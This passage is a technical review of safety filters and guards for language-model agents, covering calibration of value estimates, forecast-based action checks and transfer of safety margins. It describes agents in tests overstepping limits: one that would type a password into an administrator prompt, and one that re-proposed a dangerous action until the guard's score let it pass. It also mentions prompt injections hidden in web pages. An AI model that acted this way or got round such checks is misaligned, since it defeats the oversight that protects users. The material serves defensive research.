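The best evidence on applying one model's value estimates to another comes from mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and many users read the score as the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. The reward model receives the text but not the identity of the model writing it. If two models have 80% and 40% chances of reaching a correct answer from the same partial solution, a single score must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points for one of them.

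In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for a leading open process reward model. They sampled continuations from six language models, compared the continuations' success rates with the reward model's scores, and then recalibrated the scores using each language model's own continuations. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points for four of the language models.

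| Model writing the solution | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. On the standard MATH500 problems, they were largest for the weakest model. On the harder AIME competition problems, even the stronger models had large errors, so a difference between models can't be the only cause.

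The overestimates lowered accuracy when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts to make at each problem. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the original scores led to about one attempt per problem and 22.8% accuracy. Recalibrated scores led to about 41 attempts and 46.2% accuracy, close to the 47.6% from always making 64. A safety filter with the same bias would overestimate the chance of a safe ending and let risky text through.

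Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two causes. If a score R learned from one model's continuations, its error for another model is

$$R-V=(R-W)+(W-V),$$

where W is now the first model's true chance of success and V the second's. The first bracket is the predictor's own error and the second is policy mismatch. In their tests without policy mismatch, errors on familiar problems were centred on zero. When a weak model with two billion parameters wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

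As a remedy, they train several predictors and give more weight to the lower scores. This reduces overestimates, but the combined score can't fall below the lowest prediction. If the predictors give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the true chance is 0.4, the result is at least 0.7. Another approach, *$V_0$* (2026), gives the predictor a record of the current model's past performance, so one predictor can serve many models. It predicts success only from the initial prompt, before the model has written anything.

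Scores that have shifted can still be good enough for ranking. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a single process reward model chose the best of 64 solutions from each of three language models. Using its choices instead of a majority vote raised accuracy from 22.8% to 35.4% for the weakest model, from 63.2% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 70.6% to 71.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Ranking only requires better solutions to get higher scores, whereas a filter that must keep the chance of harm below 1% needs accurate scores.

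These results may not carry over directly to safety. A weaker model usually solves fewer mathematics problems, so the direction of the error is often predictable, but a smaller model may refuse harmful requests more or less often than the deployed model. Einbinder and colleagues trained their safety predictor for the same model it filtered, so their experiments don't test transfer between models.

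### Letting the deployed model write first

Text usually does no harm until someone reads it, so the deployed model can write its real continuation before the filter decides. *CARE* (2025) holds new tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user. A guard model checks the text so far, including the buffer. If it finds something unsafe, the system deletes the buffered text and the deployed model tries again, for example after writing a short criticism of its own answer.

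Checking buffered text avoids policy mismatch because the guard reads what the deployed model wrote. The guard can still mislabel the text or miss harm that only becomes visible after the buffer ends. Holding back the whole answer removes the second problem. A 500-token answer then takes 500 tokens plus the guard's check, compared with the 1.25 million tokens needed to simulate ten continuations at every step. However, the user has to wait for the full answer, and the model has to rewrite any answer the guard rejects. Value prediction is therefore most useful when the system must show text as it is written, or when rewriting rejected answers would take too long.

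## Checking an AI agent's actions against predicted consequences

A filter can read a whole text answer before releasing it, but it can't hold back the effects of a tool call that has already run. A guard for an agent therefore has to judge an action, such as sending an email or changing a file, before seeing the result. Several recent guards use a learned model, usually a language model, to predict that result. Most make a single prediction for each proposed action instead of running many rollouts. The prediction often includes what the agent will do next, so the model acts as a surrogate for the agent as well as its environment.

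### SafePred: one forecast for each action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In the paper's motivating example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. This works, but it breaks other services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

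For each proposed action, SafePred follows these steps:

1. The predictor, a language model, receives the task, a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the safety rules, the agent's plan and a short history of up to seven steps.
2. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or cause something irreversible.
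3. It lists the safety rules that the action would break, and the guard converts the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is no higher than 0.7, the agent acts. Otherwise the guard sends back an explanation and a suggested alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

The long-term forecast is a short written assessment, not a rollout. Chen and colleagues avoid step-by-step simulation because they consider it unreliable on screens that change or that an attacker can alter at any time. The score measures the severity of the predicted violations, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. A designer can't derive this threshold from a probability limit such as the office agent's 1%.

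One published case shows how such a forecast includes the agent's own behaviour. The agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The predictor forecast that a password prompt would appear and that the agent would type "password" into it. The action scored 0.8, so the guard blocked it, and the agent then left the prompt for the user to answer. Because the forecast depended on how the agent would respond to the prompt, it could have been a false alarm with a more careful agent.

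#### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm has desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page. WASP tests prompt injections on websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules and the percentage it completed. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard that also used Qwen3-Max, judges actions without forecasting their consequences.

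| Guard | OS-Harm, compliant | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, compliant | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred had the best result in every column. It improved compliance on WASP by 42.8 points, but HarmonyGuard improved it by 38.1 points without forecasting consequences. Chen and colleagues also classify every risk in WASP as short-term, so that benchmark provides little evidence about delayed harm. The OS-Harm result is one violation in 100 tasks, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.7% on the violation rate.

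Smaller predictors helped less. SafePred-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to predict consequences, raised compliance on OS-Harm to 94.0%. But they trained it on responses that larger models had generated on the same benchmark, so this result may overstate how well it would do on new tasks.

Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35.0% of the tasks with long-term risks, but this is apparently an error. The same figure is its success rate on the whole OS-Harm benchmark, where it completed 35 of 100 tasks. It completed 42.9% of the 56 short-term tasks, or 24, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guard.

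SafePred raised compliance on the long-term tasks from 41 of 44 to all 44. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied on all 44 but completed only one. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast from SafePred, compliance returned to 41 and the agent completed 10 tasks. The long-term forecast may help, but the evidence from this benchmark is a difference of three tasks in compliance and one in completion.

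### Other ways to predict what an agent will do

#### Counting what the agent did before

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, uses recorded runs of the agent instead of a language model's forecast. For a household robot, experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs moved from one state to another and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. It then computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

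The counts combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so ProbGuard needs no separate surrogate for the agent. They may become inaccurate if the agent is updated or if the guard's warnings change the agent's behaviour. The chain can also be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something that affects later steps.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs for each household task, but their formal guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even that error would be far too large for the office agent's 1% limit.

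In driving tests, raising ProbGuard's safety threshold led to earlier warnings but more false alarms. When it required a 30% predicted chance of staying safe, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. Requiring 70% gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario.

#### Removing dangerous tools

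*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places a guard on the server that gives an agent its tools. The guard predicts the state that would follow a proposed tool call. If that state is unsafe, the guard blocks the call. If the state is safe but some tools would be dangerous there, the guard hides those tools before the agent chooses its next action. For example, after an agent logs in as an administrator, the guard may hide the tool for disabling the firewall.

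Hiding a tool works whether or not the agent would have used it, so this part of the guard doesn't need to predict the agent's choice. The guard does need to identify dangerous tools. It learned to do this from recorded steps in which agents caused harm, so it may miss a tool that those agents never misused. In one published failure, it overlooked an ambiguous match in a search for a guest's name. The second check then blocked an email that would have sent private access records to the wrong person.

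#### Writing out the agent's next steps

In *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a guard called VANGUARD first writes a short forecast of what the agent is most likely to do, including which tools it will call, and then judges whether the agent's run will be safe. Half of the training reward for a forecast came from its similarity to the recorded continuation, and half from how much it helped the judge.

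VANGUARD learned from runs of an uncensored Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, but in the tests it guarded a different agent, Qwen3-32B. It still reduced the average attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the harmful outcome occurred, from 39.7% to 7.1% across four benchmarks. This suggests that a guard can work on an agent other than the one it learned from, although each result comes from a single run.

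Another test separated forecasting errors from the guard's other errors. Across three benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 12.3% when VANGUARD judged without a forecast, 7.2% with its own forecast and 5.2% with a summary of the true continuation. Better forecasts could have lowered the rate by about 2 more percentage points. The true continuation replaces predictions about both the agent and its tools, so this test can't show how much of the 2 points came from policy mismatch.

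A forecast of the *most likely* future is also poorly suited to detecting rare harm. If the office agent creates a public link in 2% of runs, the most likely future contains no link, but the risk is twice the permitted 1%. To estimate that risk, the guard would need to sample many futures or use a predictor that gives accurate probabilities.

#### Phone screens and compressed states

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the written-forecast approach to agents that operate phones. The guard first screens the user's instruction for malicious intent. If the instruction passes, the guard predicts the effect of each proposed action, such as a tap, before the phone carries it out.

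DreamGuard, the guardrail by Lin and colleagues, keeps a compressed numerical summary of the agent's run and predicts how the proposed action would change it, without writing the prediction out. It also estimates the immediate hazard and the risk accumulated so far. The method resembles the latent world models that robots use, with tool calls in place of motor commands.

#### Safety gains and lost work

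The next table compares harm and completed work for three of these guards. The tests differ, so the rows show the trade-off within each test but cannot be used to rank the guards.

| Guard and test | Unsafe runs, no guard | Unsafe runs, guarded | Completed, no guard | Completed, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard, stops the robot | 40.6% | 2.6% | 59.4% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, warns the robot | 40.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% | 47.7% |
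| SafeMCP, GPT-4o on ToolEmu | 58% | 1% | 25% | 22% |
| VANGUARD on AgentDojo | 16.6% | 5.4% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

In the first row, the strictest version of ProbGuard prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work, so a safety figure needs a completion figure beside it. A simple check is to divide unsafe runs by completed ones, because a guard that stopped runs at random would reduce both in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. ProbGuard lowered the ratio from 0.68 to 0.25 by stopping the robot and to 0.29 by warning it, so both versions did better than random stopping. The warning version completed more than four times as many tasks as the stopping version.

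### Three levels of involvement

The study by Zhao and colleagues tests how much a forecast should influence the agent. They compared three arrangements:

- With no prediction, the agent acts under the environment's ordinary rules.
- With optional prediction, the agent can ask for a forecast of a proposed action but may ignore the answer.
- With enforced prediction, the guard checks each eligible action and sends rejected ones back for revision.

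Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own predictor. The office tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark that tests whether agents respect limits on tools, files and the flow of information. It scores adherence to these limits and task completion separately, each from 0 to 100, and the table gives both scores.

| Agent | Adherence: none | Optional | Enforced | Completion: none | Optional | Enforced |
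|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced prediction improved adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It left Gemini's completion score almost unchanged but lowered GLM's by 8.4 points. Optional prediction lowered adherence for two agents and raised it slightly for the other two.

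Results were less favourable on the household tasks, where the main measure was the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe. Enforced prediction raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. The largest drop was GLM's, from 28.3% to 21.2%.

Small differences in this household test may mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success was 27.5% with no prediction, 26.0% with enforced prediction, and 22.0% with optional prediction. Terra never requested a forecast in the optional arrangement, so the 5.5-point drop from no prediction must have come from chance or from some other effect of the arrangement, such as the mention of an extra tool.

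#### Agents that ignore forecasts

When prediction is optional, it helps only if the agent asks for a forecast and uses it well. In the office tasks, agents asked for a forecast at least once in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action after seeing it, but only 0% to 20% of the recorded changes corrected an unsafe action. In the household tasks, agents asked for a forecast in at most 16% of runs.

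*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem outside safety. Many agents tended not to use a world model even when it would have helped, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. When agents did use one, they often simulated only a single future, failed to compare alternatives, or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning.

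A forecast can also falsely reassure an agent. In one case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it. The predictor found no private data or unauthorised tool calls and returned a risk of zero. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

Enforcing the check doesn't remove this problem, because the agent can keep proposing similar actions until one passes. In a household case, the guard stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and instructed it to switch the strip off first, but the strip had no switch the agent could operate. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

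If a predictor misses 10% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes three equivalent dangerous actions has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one past it. A guard should therefore record why it rejected an action and require evidence that the danger has gone before allowing a similar one.

### Why later steps are harder to forecast

Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that they did worse at longer horizons. The first horizon is the action under review, and each later horizon is one further action in the recording.

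Overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well predictors found dangerous actions. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels everything safe is 95% accurate, but its recall, the share of dangerous actions it finds, is zero. For several predictors, recall fell sharply after the first horizon even though accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged the later action directly, and some predictors' recall recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

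This decline comes from both policy mismatch and model error, because the predictor has to predict the agent's choices as well as its tools' replies. If it predicted each of the agent's next five choices correctly 75% of the time, independently, it would follow the recorded path to the sixth action only 24% of the time, even with a perfect simulation of the tools. The chance of leaving the path grows with the horizon, as the coupling bound describes.

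Even an exact copy of the agent could fail this test. Suppose the agent publishes a file in 30% of runs from the same state. A recording shows only one run, so a predictor that correctly estimates the risk at 30% will still be wrong about some recordings when it has to answer yes or no.

The scoring may also make predictions look worse than they would be in a filter. Suppose the agent publishes a private file at the third action, but the predictor forecasts this for the fourth. The test counts a missed danger at the third horizon and a false alarm at the fourth. A filter that checks only whether the file will become public within six steps would have received a correct warning.

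An engineer could separate the causes with three more tests on the same recordings:

- Give the predictor the recorded tool replies and ask for the agent's next action. Errors here measure how well it imitates the agent.
- Give it the recorded actions and ask for the tool replies. Errors here are model error.
- Give it the complete recorded continuation and ask whether it is safe. Errors here come from the judge.

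The first test should also include a second run of the deployed agent, to show how often the agent matches its own recorded choice.

#### Does it help to use the same model?

A predictor built on the same language model as the agent might better anticipate the agent's choices. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared three predictors on the office tasks, keeping Qwen3.5-27B as the agent.

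| Predictor | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, enforced prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 | 81.5 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 | 81.1 | 3.7 |

The comparison is only suggestive because each predictor has its own baseline. The baseline runs all used the same agent without a predictor, yet their scores differ by up to 2.0 points. With 76.8 as the baseline for every row, Gemini would gain 4.7 points and DeepSeek 4.3, which reverses their order. The Qwen predictor would still lead, but that may be because it was better at applying the rules or at writing advice the agent could use.

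Some policy mismatch remains even when the predictor and the agent use the same model. The predictor receives different instructions from the agent, and a model asked to describe a likely future may not choose the actions it would take when doing the task. To test whether sharing a model reduces the mismatch, the engineer would have to compare the predicted actions with the agent's actual ones.

### The cost of checking

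The office tasks used about 6.3 times as many tokens with enforced prediction as with none. The household tasks used about 3.2 times as many, up from about 44,700 to 140,800 per task. The predictor has to read the task history and the safety rules at every check, and each rejected action adds another proposal by the agent and another check.

SafePred's overhead was smaller. It raised average token use on OS-Harm from about 133,000 to 248,000, a factor of 1.9, but tasks took about three times as long.

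With SafeMCP, the total cost on ToolEmu fell from $2.42 to $1.50. The guard added only about $0.02 because it runs on a small model, while calls to the more expensive agent fell from 584 to 382. Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute the saving to ending unsafe paths early. Stopping useful work could also lower the cost, so cost per completed task is a better comparison for buyers.

ProbGuard does most of its computation before deployment. Once it has calculated the risk of each state in the household tasks, it can look up a state's risk in less than 50 milliseconds. This works because experts have reduced the household to at most a few dozen states. It would be difficult to do the same for an agent that reads arbitrary emails.

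A single forecast takes much less compute than the 19,000 policy calls in the earlier rollout example, but it doesn't provide a sample from which to estimate a 1% risk. A designer could use single forecasts to flag suspicious actions and run full rollouts only for those, provided that the forecasts miss very few dangerous actions.

### Testing whether the forecast makes the agent safer

A guard can raise a safety score by making the agent do less. Zhao and colleagues ran several controls that can reveal this. An engineer can turn them into a test procedure, using the same agent and tasks each time:

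1. Run the agent without the guard and then with it. Record both harm and completed work.
2. Keep the guard's verdicts, but replace its explanations with unrelated text.
3. Reverse the forecasts, so that the guard allows what it would have blocked and blocks what it would have allowed.
4. Replace each forecast with the result of running the proposed action in a sandbox.

The table gives adherence, followed by completion, for three agents in the office tasks.

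| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

#### Unrelated explanations

With unrelated explanations, Qwen's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The agent could score well on safety without a meaningful explanation, but it needed one to find another way to finish the task after the guard rejected an action.

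If a guard still improves safety in this test, the improvement comes from blocking actions, not from the agent learning about the danger. A large drop in task completion shows that rejections without useful advice obstruct the agent's work. The effect varies between agents. For Gemini, unrelated explanations lowered both adherence and completion.

Zhao and colleagues kept the original risk judgments in this control, so the guard could still block the right actions while giving a meaningless reason. The control therefore does not show that the forecasts were useless. A stricter placebo would also shuffle the risk judgments, so that the guard blocked the same share of actions but chose them at random. If safety improved as much with random blocking, the forecasts would have contributed nothing beyond the effect of interrupting the agent.

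#### Reversed forecasts

All three agents had better adherence with the reversed guard than with the normal one, and Gemini's was perfect, but the agents completed very little. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a guard that reverses its verdicts blocks most of them. If 95 of 100 actions are harmless and the normal guard judges 90% of both harmless and dangerous actions correctly, the reversed guard blocks 86 of the 100. It also allows most of the dangerous actions, but the agent may never get far enough to propose them.

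This test checks whether the safety measure can distinguish a good guard from an obstructive one. Adherence alone can't do this in these office tasks, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Dividing harm by completed work doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Gemini had no recorded harm under the reversed guard. The engineer should therefore set a minimum completion score before comparing guards on safety.

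#### Running the action in a sandbox

Running the proposed action in a sandbox removes the predictor's error about the immediate result, as long as the sandbox behaves like the real system. This test does not predict the agent's later choices, so it can still miss delayed harm.

For Gemini, using sandbox results instead of normal forecasts raised adherence by 10.2 points and completion by 1.5 points, so inaccurate forecasts were probably limiting that guard. For Qwen and GLM, adherence was slightly lower with the sandbox than with normal forecasts. Better next-step forecasts would therefore be unlikely to help those agents much, and their remaining violations need another explanation, such as risks that appear only at later steps or rules that the checks don't cover.

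The sandbox also shows whether a guard's false alarms obstruct work. If an agent completes much more work with sandbox results than with forecasts, at the same level of safety, the forecasts have been blocking harmless actions. None of the three agents completed much more with the sandbox, and Qwen completed less.

An engineer can measure policy mismatch by letting the sandbox run for several more steps. The surrogate chooses the actions after the first in one set of runs, and a copy of the deployed agent chooses them in the other. Both sets use the same starting states, tools and judge, so the difference between their rates of harm is the part of the error that comes from policy mismatch. Comparing the surrogate's sandbox runs with its ordinary simulated rollouts gives the part that comes from model error.

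## What lets a margin carry over to a new policy

A company that updates its office agent will want to keep its existing filter. A margin transfers if the guarantee it gives for one surrogate and one deployed policy also holds for another policy or an updated version of the same one. For the office agent, the guarantee is that the chance of a leak stays below 1% from every permitted starting state. A filter can do well in tests on a new agent even if its margin doesn't transfer, because good test results don't establish that the chance stays below 1% from every one of those states.

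### What transfer requires

Let $p(\pi)$ be the real probability of harm under policy π, $\hat p$ the surrogate's estimate and m the margin. The margin transfers across a set of policies Π if

$$p(\pi)-\hat p\le m\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ in }\Pi\text{ and every permitted starting state.}$$

No useful margin covers every policy when the filter relies on a surrogate of the agent. If the filter checks only once, an agent that always publishes the client list at its second step will leak it, whatever the surrogate predicted. The designer therefore has to specify the set Π of policies the margin should cover and bound the surrogate's mismatch with each of them. For example, the designer can pick a reference agent and include every policy within a fixed total variation distance of it in every state. Suppose the surrogate is within 0.0001 of the reference agent and Π contains all policies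 within 0.0003 of it. The surrogate is then within 0.0004 of every policy in Π, so the office agent's margin of 0.8 percentage points covers them all for 20 steps.

The bound must also use an error measure that limits harm, such as total variation distance or, for a drone that must not hit anything, distance in metres. A similarity score between predicted and actual tool calls fails for the same reason embedding distance does.

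An average mismatch measured on the old policy's runs is weak evidence about states that only the new policy reaches. For example, if the update adds a calendar tool, the old logs contain no calendar invitations with client files attached. The bound on the mismatch has to hold in the states that the new policy reaches while the filter is on.

The backup has to work from those states too. Suppose the old agent always saved a copy of a database before changing it, and the backup restores that copy. If the updated agent skips this step to save time, the backup has nothing to restore.

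Finally, the designer needs a rule for when the margin lapses. The rule can list the agent version, instructions, sampling settings, tools and kinds of task that the margin covers, along with the evidence that would contradict the mismatch bound. If the deployment falls outside what the margin covers, or such evidence appears, the filter switches to a stricter mode, such as asking a person to approve each action, until someone measures the mismatch again.

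The backup design doesn't need the mismatch bound, but it still depends on a working backup and a simulator that is accurate in the states the new policy reaches.

### Approximate simulation relations

Control theorists have long studied when a safety proof for a simple system also covers a more complicated one. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, use approximate simulation relations for this. Such a relation is a set of pairs, each made up of a state of the real system and a state of the surrogate. It has precision δ if every pair meets two conditions:

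1. The quantities an observer would measure in the two states, such as position, differ by at most δ.
2. For every move the real system can make, the surrogate has a move with the same label that leads to another pair in the set. The label may be an action or an amount of elapsed time.

If every starting state of the real system has a partner in the surrogate, the two systems can stay paired forever, so the real system always stays within δ of a state the surrogate can reach. For example, if a drone's surrogate has a precision δ of 0.3 metres and can never come within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, the drone cannot hit an obstacle.

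Precisions add up, so a margin can remain valid after the policy is updated. Suppose the old drone controller matches every move of the new one to within 0.2 metres, and the surrogate matches the old controller to within 0.3 metres. The surrogate then matches the new controller to within 0.5 metres, so a margin of 0.6 metres is still large enough.

To find a precision δ, engineers can look for a simulation function, which assigns each pair of a real state and a surrogate state a number at least as large as the distance between their measurements. Whatever the real system does, the surrogate must have a response that keeps this number from growing. The function's largest value over the starting pairs is then a valid δ. The function serves much the same purpose as the invariant error set in tube-based control.

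Girard and Pappas tested the method on a system with 100 state variables. Computing every state the full system could reach took 51 seconds. With a six-variable model, the computation took less than a second, including the error bound, but the bound was too large to prove safety. With a ten-variable model, it took about four seconds and proved that the full system was safe. A cruder surrogate can be enough to prove safety if the system stays farther from danger.

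Whether the margin carries over depends mostly on the second condition, which a language-model agent will rarely satisfy in a useful way. Suppose the agent creates a public link with probability one in a million. If the surrogate can also create the link, it can reach the leak, and the safety proof fails. If it can't, it has no action that matches the agent's, and the second condition fails. The method therefore suits an office agent only where the tools make the harmful action impossible.

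The two systems' moves must also have the same label, so the systems cannot take different actions. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) relaxes this requirement by letting the two systems' inputs differ by up to a chosen amount. This is closer to policy mismatch, but the difference must still be limited.

### Transferring a safety certificate

In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) use a simulation function to turn a filter for a simple model into one for a real vehicle. They start with a control barrier function $b_1$, which is zero or positive in the simple model's safe states and negative elsewhere. Every state must have at least one input that keeps $b_1$ from falling too quickly as it approaches zero.

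For a real state x, let Π(x) now stand for the closest matching state of the simple model, and let V(x) be the value of the simulation function for that pair. The new barrier function is

$$b_2(x)=b_1(\Pi(x))-\varphi(V(x)),$$

where φ converts the remaining mismatch into a margin. At runtime, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed input that keeps $b_2$ from falling too quickly.

The margin must be large enough to absorb the difference in dynamics. In the simplest case, V shrinks at a rate $c_V$, the original barrier may fall at a rate $c_b$, and the difference in dynamics lowers $b_1$ by at most $c_rV$ per unit of time. A margin of $kV$ is then enough if

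$$k(c_V-c_b)\ge c_r .$$

With $c_V=3$, $c_b=1$ and $c_r=0.4$, k must be at least 0.2. If $c_V$ is no larger than $c_b$, no margin of this form can compensate for the error.

This works only if the difference in dynamics has no effect when V is zero. A new policy may break this assumption by acting differently even when the two systems match perfectly. The constant mismatch of up to 0.1 in the earlier tube example would generally break it.

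The proof also wrongly treats the barrier condition as holding for every input. A barrier function guarantees only that some safe input exists, and the real system may be unable to carry out that input. The paper's simple model can accelerate immediately in any direction, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake. If it is upright and flying level toward an obstacle at its own height, its motors cannot slow it down at that moment, and the filter may have no acceptable input. A valid transfer also requires proof that the real system always has a safe input it can carry out.

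In a simulated flight, the filtered quadrotor avoided every obstacle, while its original path would have hit some. This flight doesn't test the margin φ. The matching state copies the quadrotor's position and velocity exactly, so V and φ(V) are always zero. The difference in dynamics is also zero. The extra clearance came from making the obstacles larger in the filter's calculations.

### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

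Engineers who can't derive an error bound from equations can measure one. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, using the same simple vehicle model for both. They repeatedly drove the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the model's prediction. They took the largest difference as the sim-to-real gap.

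If the N comparisons are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new comparison exceeds the gap with probability at most ε. For the wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave a gap of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of new comparisons with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, the gap from 100 comparisons covers at least 97% with the same confidence.

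Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances to the simulation, up to the size of the gap, and searched for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of random scenarios with 95% confidence. They report that in tests on real hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10. Those counts alone give 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate of about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

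The guarantee depends on the fixed distribution. A new controller may choose commands and reach positions in different proportions, so the 0.5% miss rate may no longer hold. A designer who knew the size of this shift could calibrate for a stricter miss rate, as in robust conformal prediction, but the size is usually unknown.

The measured gap also covers only one step, so a 0.5% miss rate per step allows up to a 10% chance of at least one miss in 20 steps. The simulated disturbances were random, whereas a real robot may always drift the same way. Without correction, a constant push of 0.1 units per step moves a robot 10 units in 100 steps, while random pushes of up to 0.1 units in either direction typically move it about 0.6 units.

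#### A gap for each state and input

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) try to avoid dependence on one distribution by estimating a separate gap for every state in a fixed range and every input in a finite list. The estimates carry over to a new policy that stays within that range and uses only those inputs, because they don't depend on how often the policy visits each state.

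To build them, Sangeerth and colleagues sampled states so densely that every other state was close to a sampled one. They ran a detailed simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and input, compared the average outcome with that of a simple model, and added an allowance for the states in between. Collecting the data for a small wheeled robot took about 8.7 hours.

A controller designed with their earlier method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. The "real" system in both tests was the detailed simulator.

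The stated guarantee holds with a probability of about 96% and covers only the average path. An average path can run safely down the middle of a corridor while individual runs hit the walls on both sides. The calculation also bounds the chance of error for only one state and input at a time. The robot had 441 possible inputs, so the chance that at least one estimate is wrong could be much higher than that bound.

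This kind of gap bounds model error for many policies at once, but not policy mismatch, because it contains no information about which input a new policy will choose.

### One filter for any language-model agent

Zhao and colleagues compared three predictors using the same agent, so their comparison doesn't test transfer to a new agent. Pandya, Bland and colleagues test this transfer in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented in 2026. They describe their filter, ReGuard, as a single mechanism that can protect any base language-model agent without retraining.

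ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning in a simulator. It learns from outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, instead of from labels on the agent's text. Like a latent safety filter, it estimates whether its own fallback policy could still avoid harm after the proposed action. If its estimates were exact and its fallback worked whenever recovery was possible, the same filter would protect every agent.

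In the main transfer test, language models steered a simulated car between obstacles. Pandya and colleagues used the same ReGuard filter with three Llama agents of one, three and eight billion parameters. For each agent, ReGuard gave the highest rate of safe arrivals among the filters they tested. A filter that simply stopped had fewer failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash.

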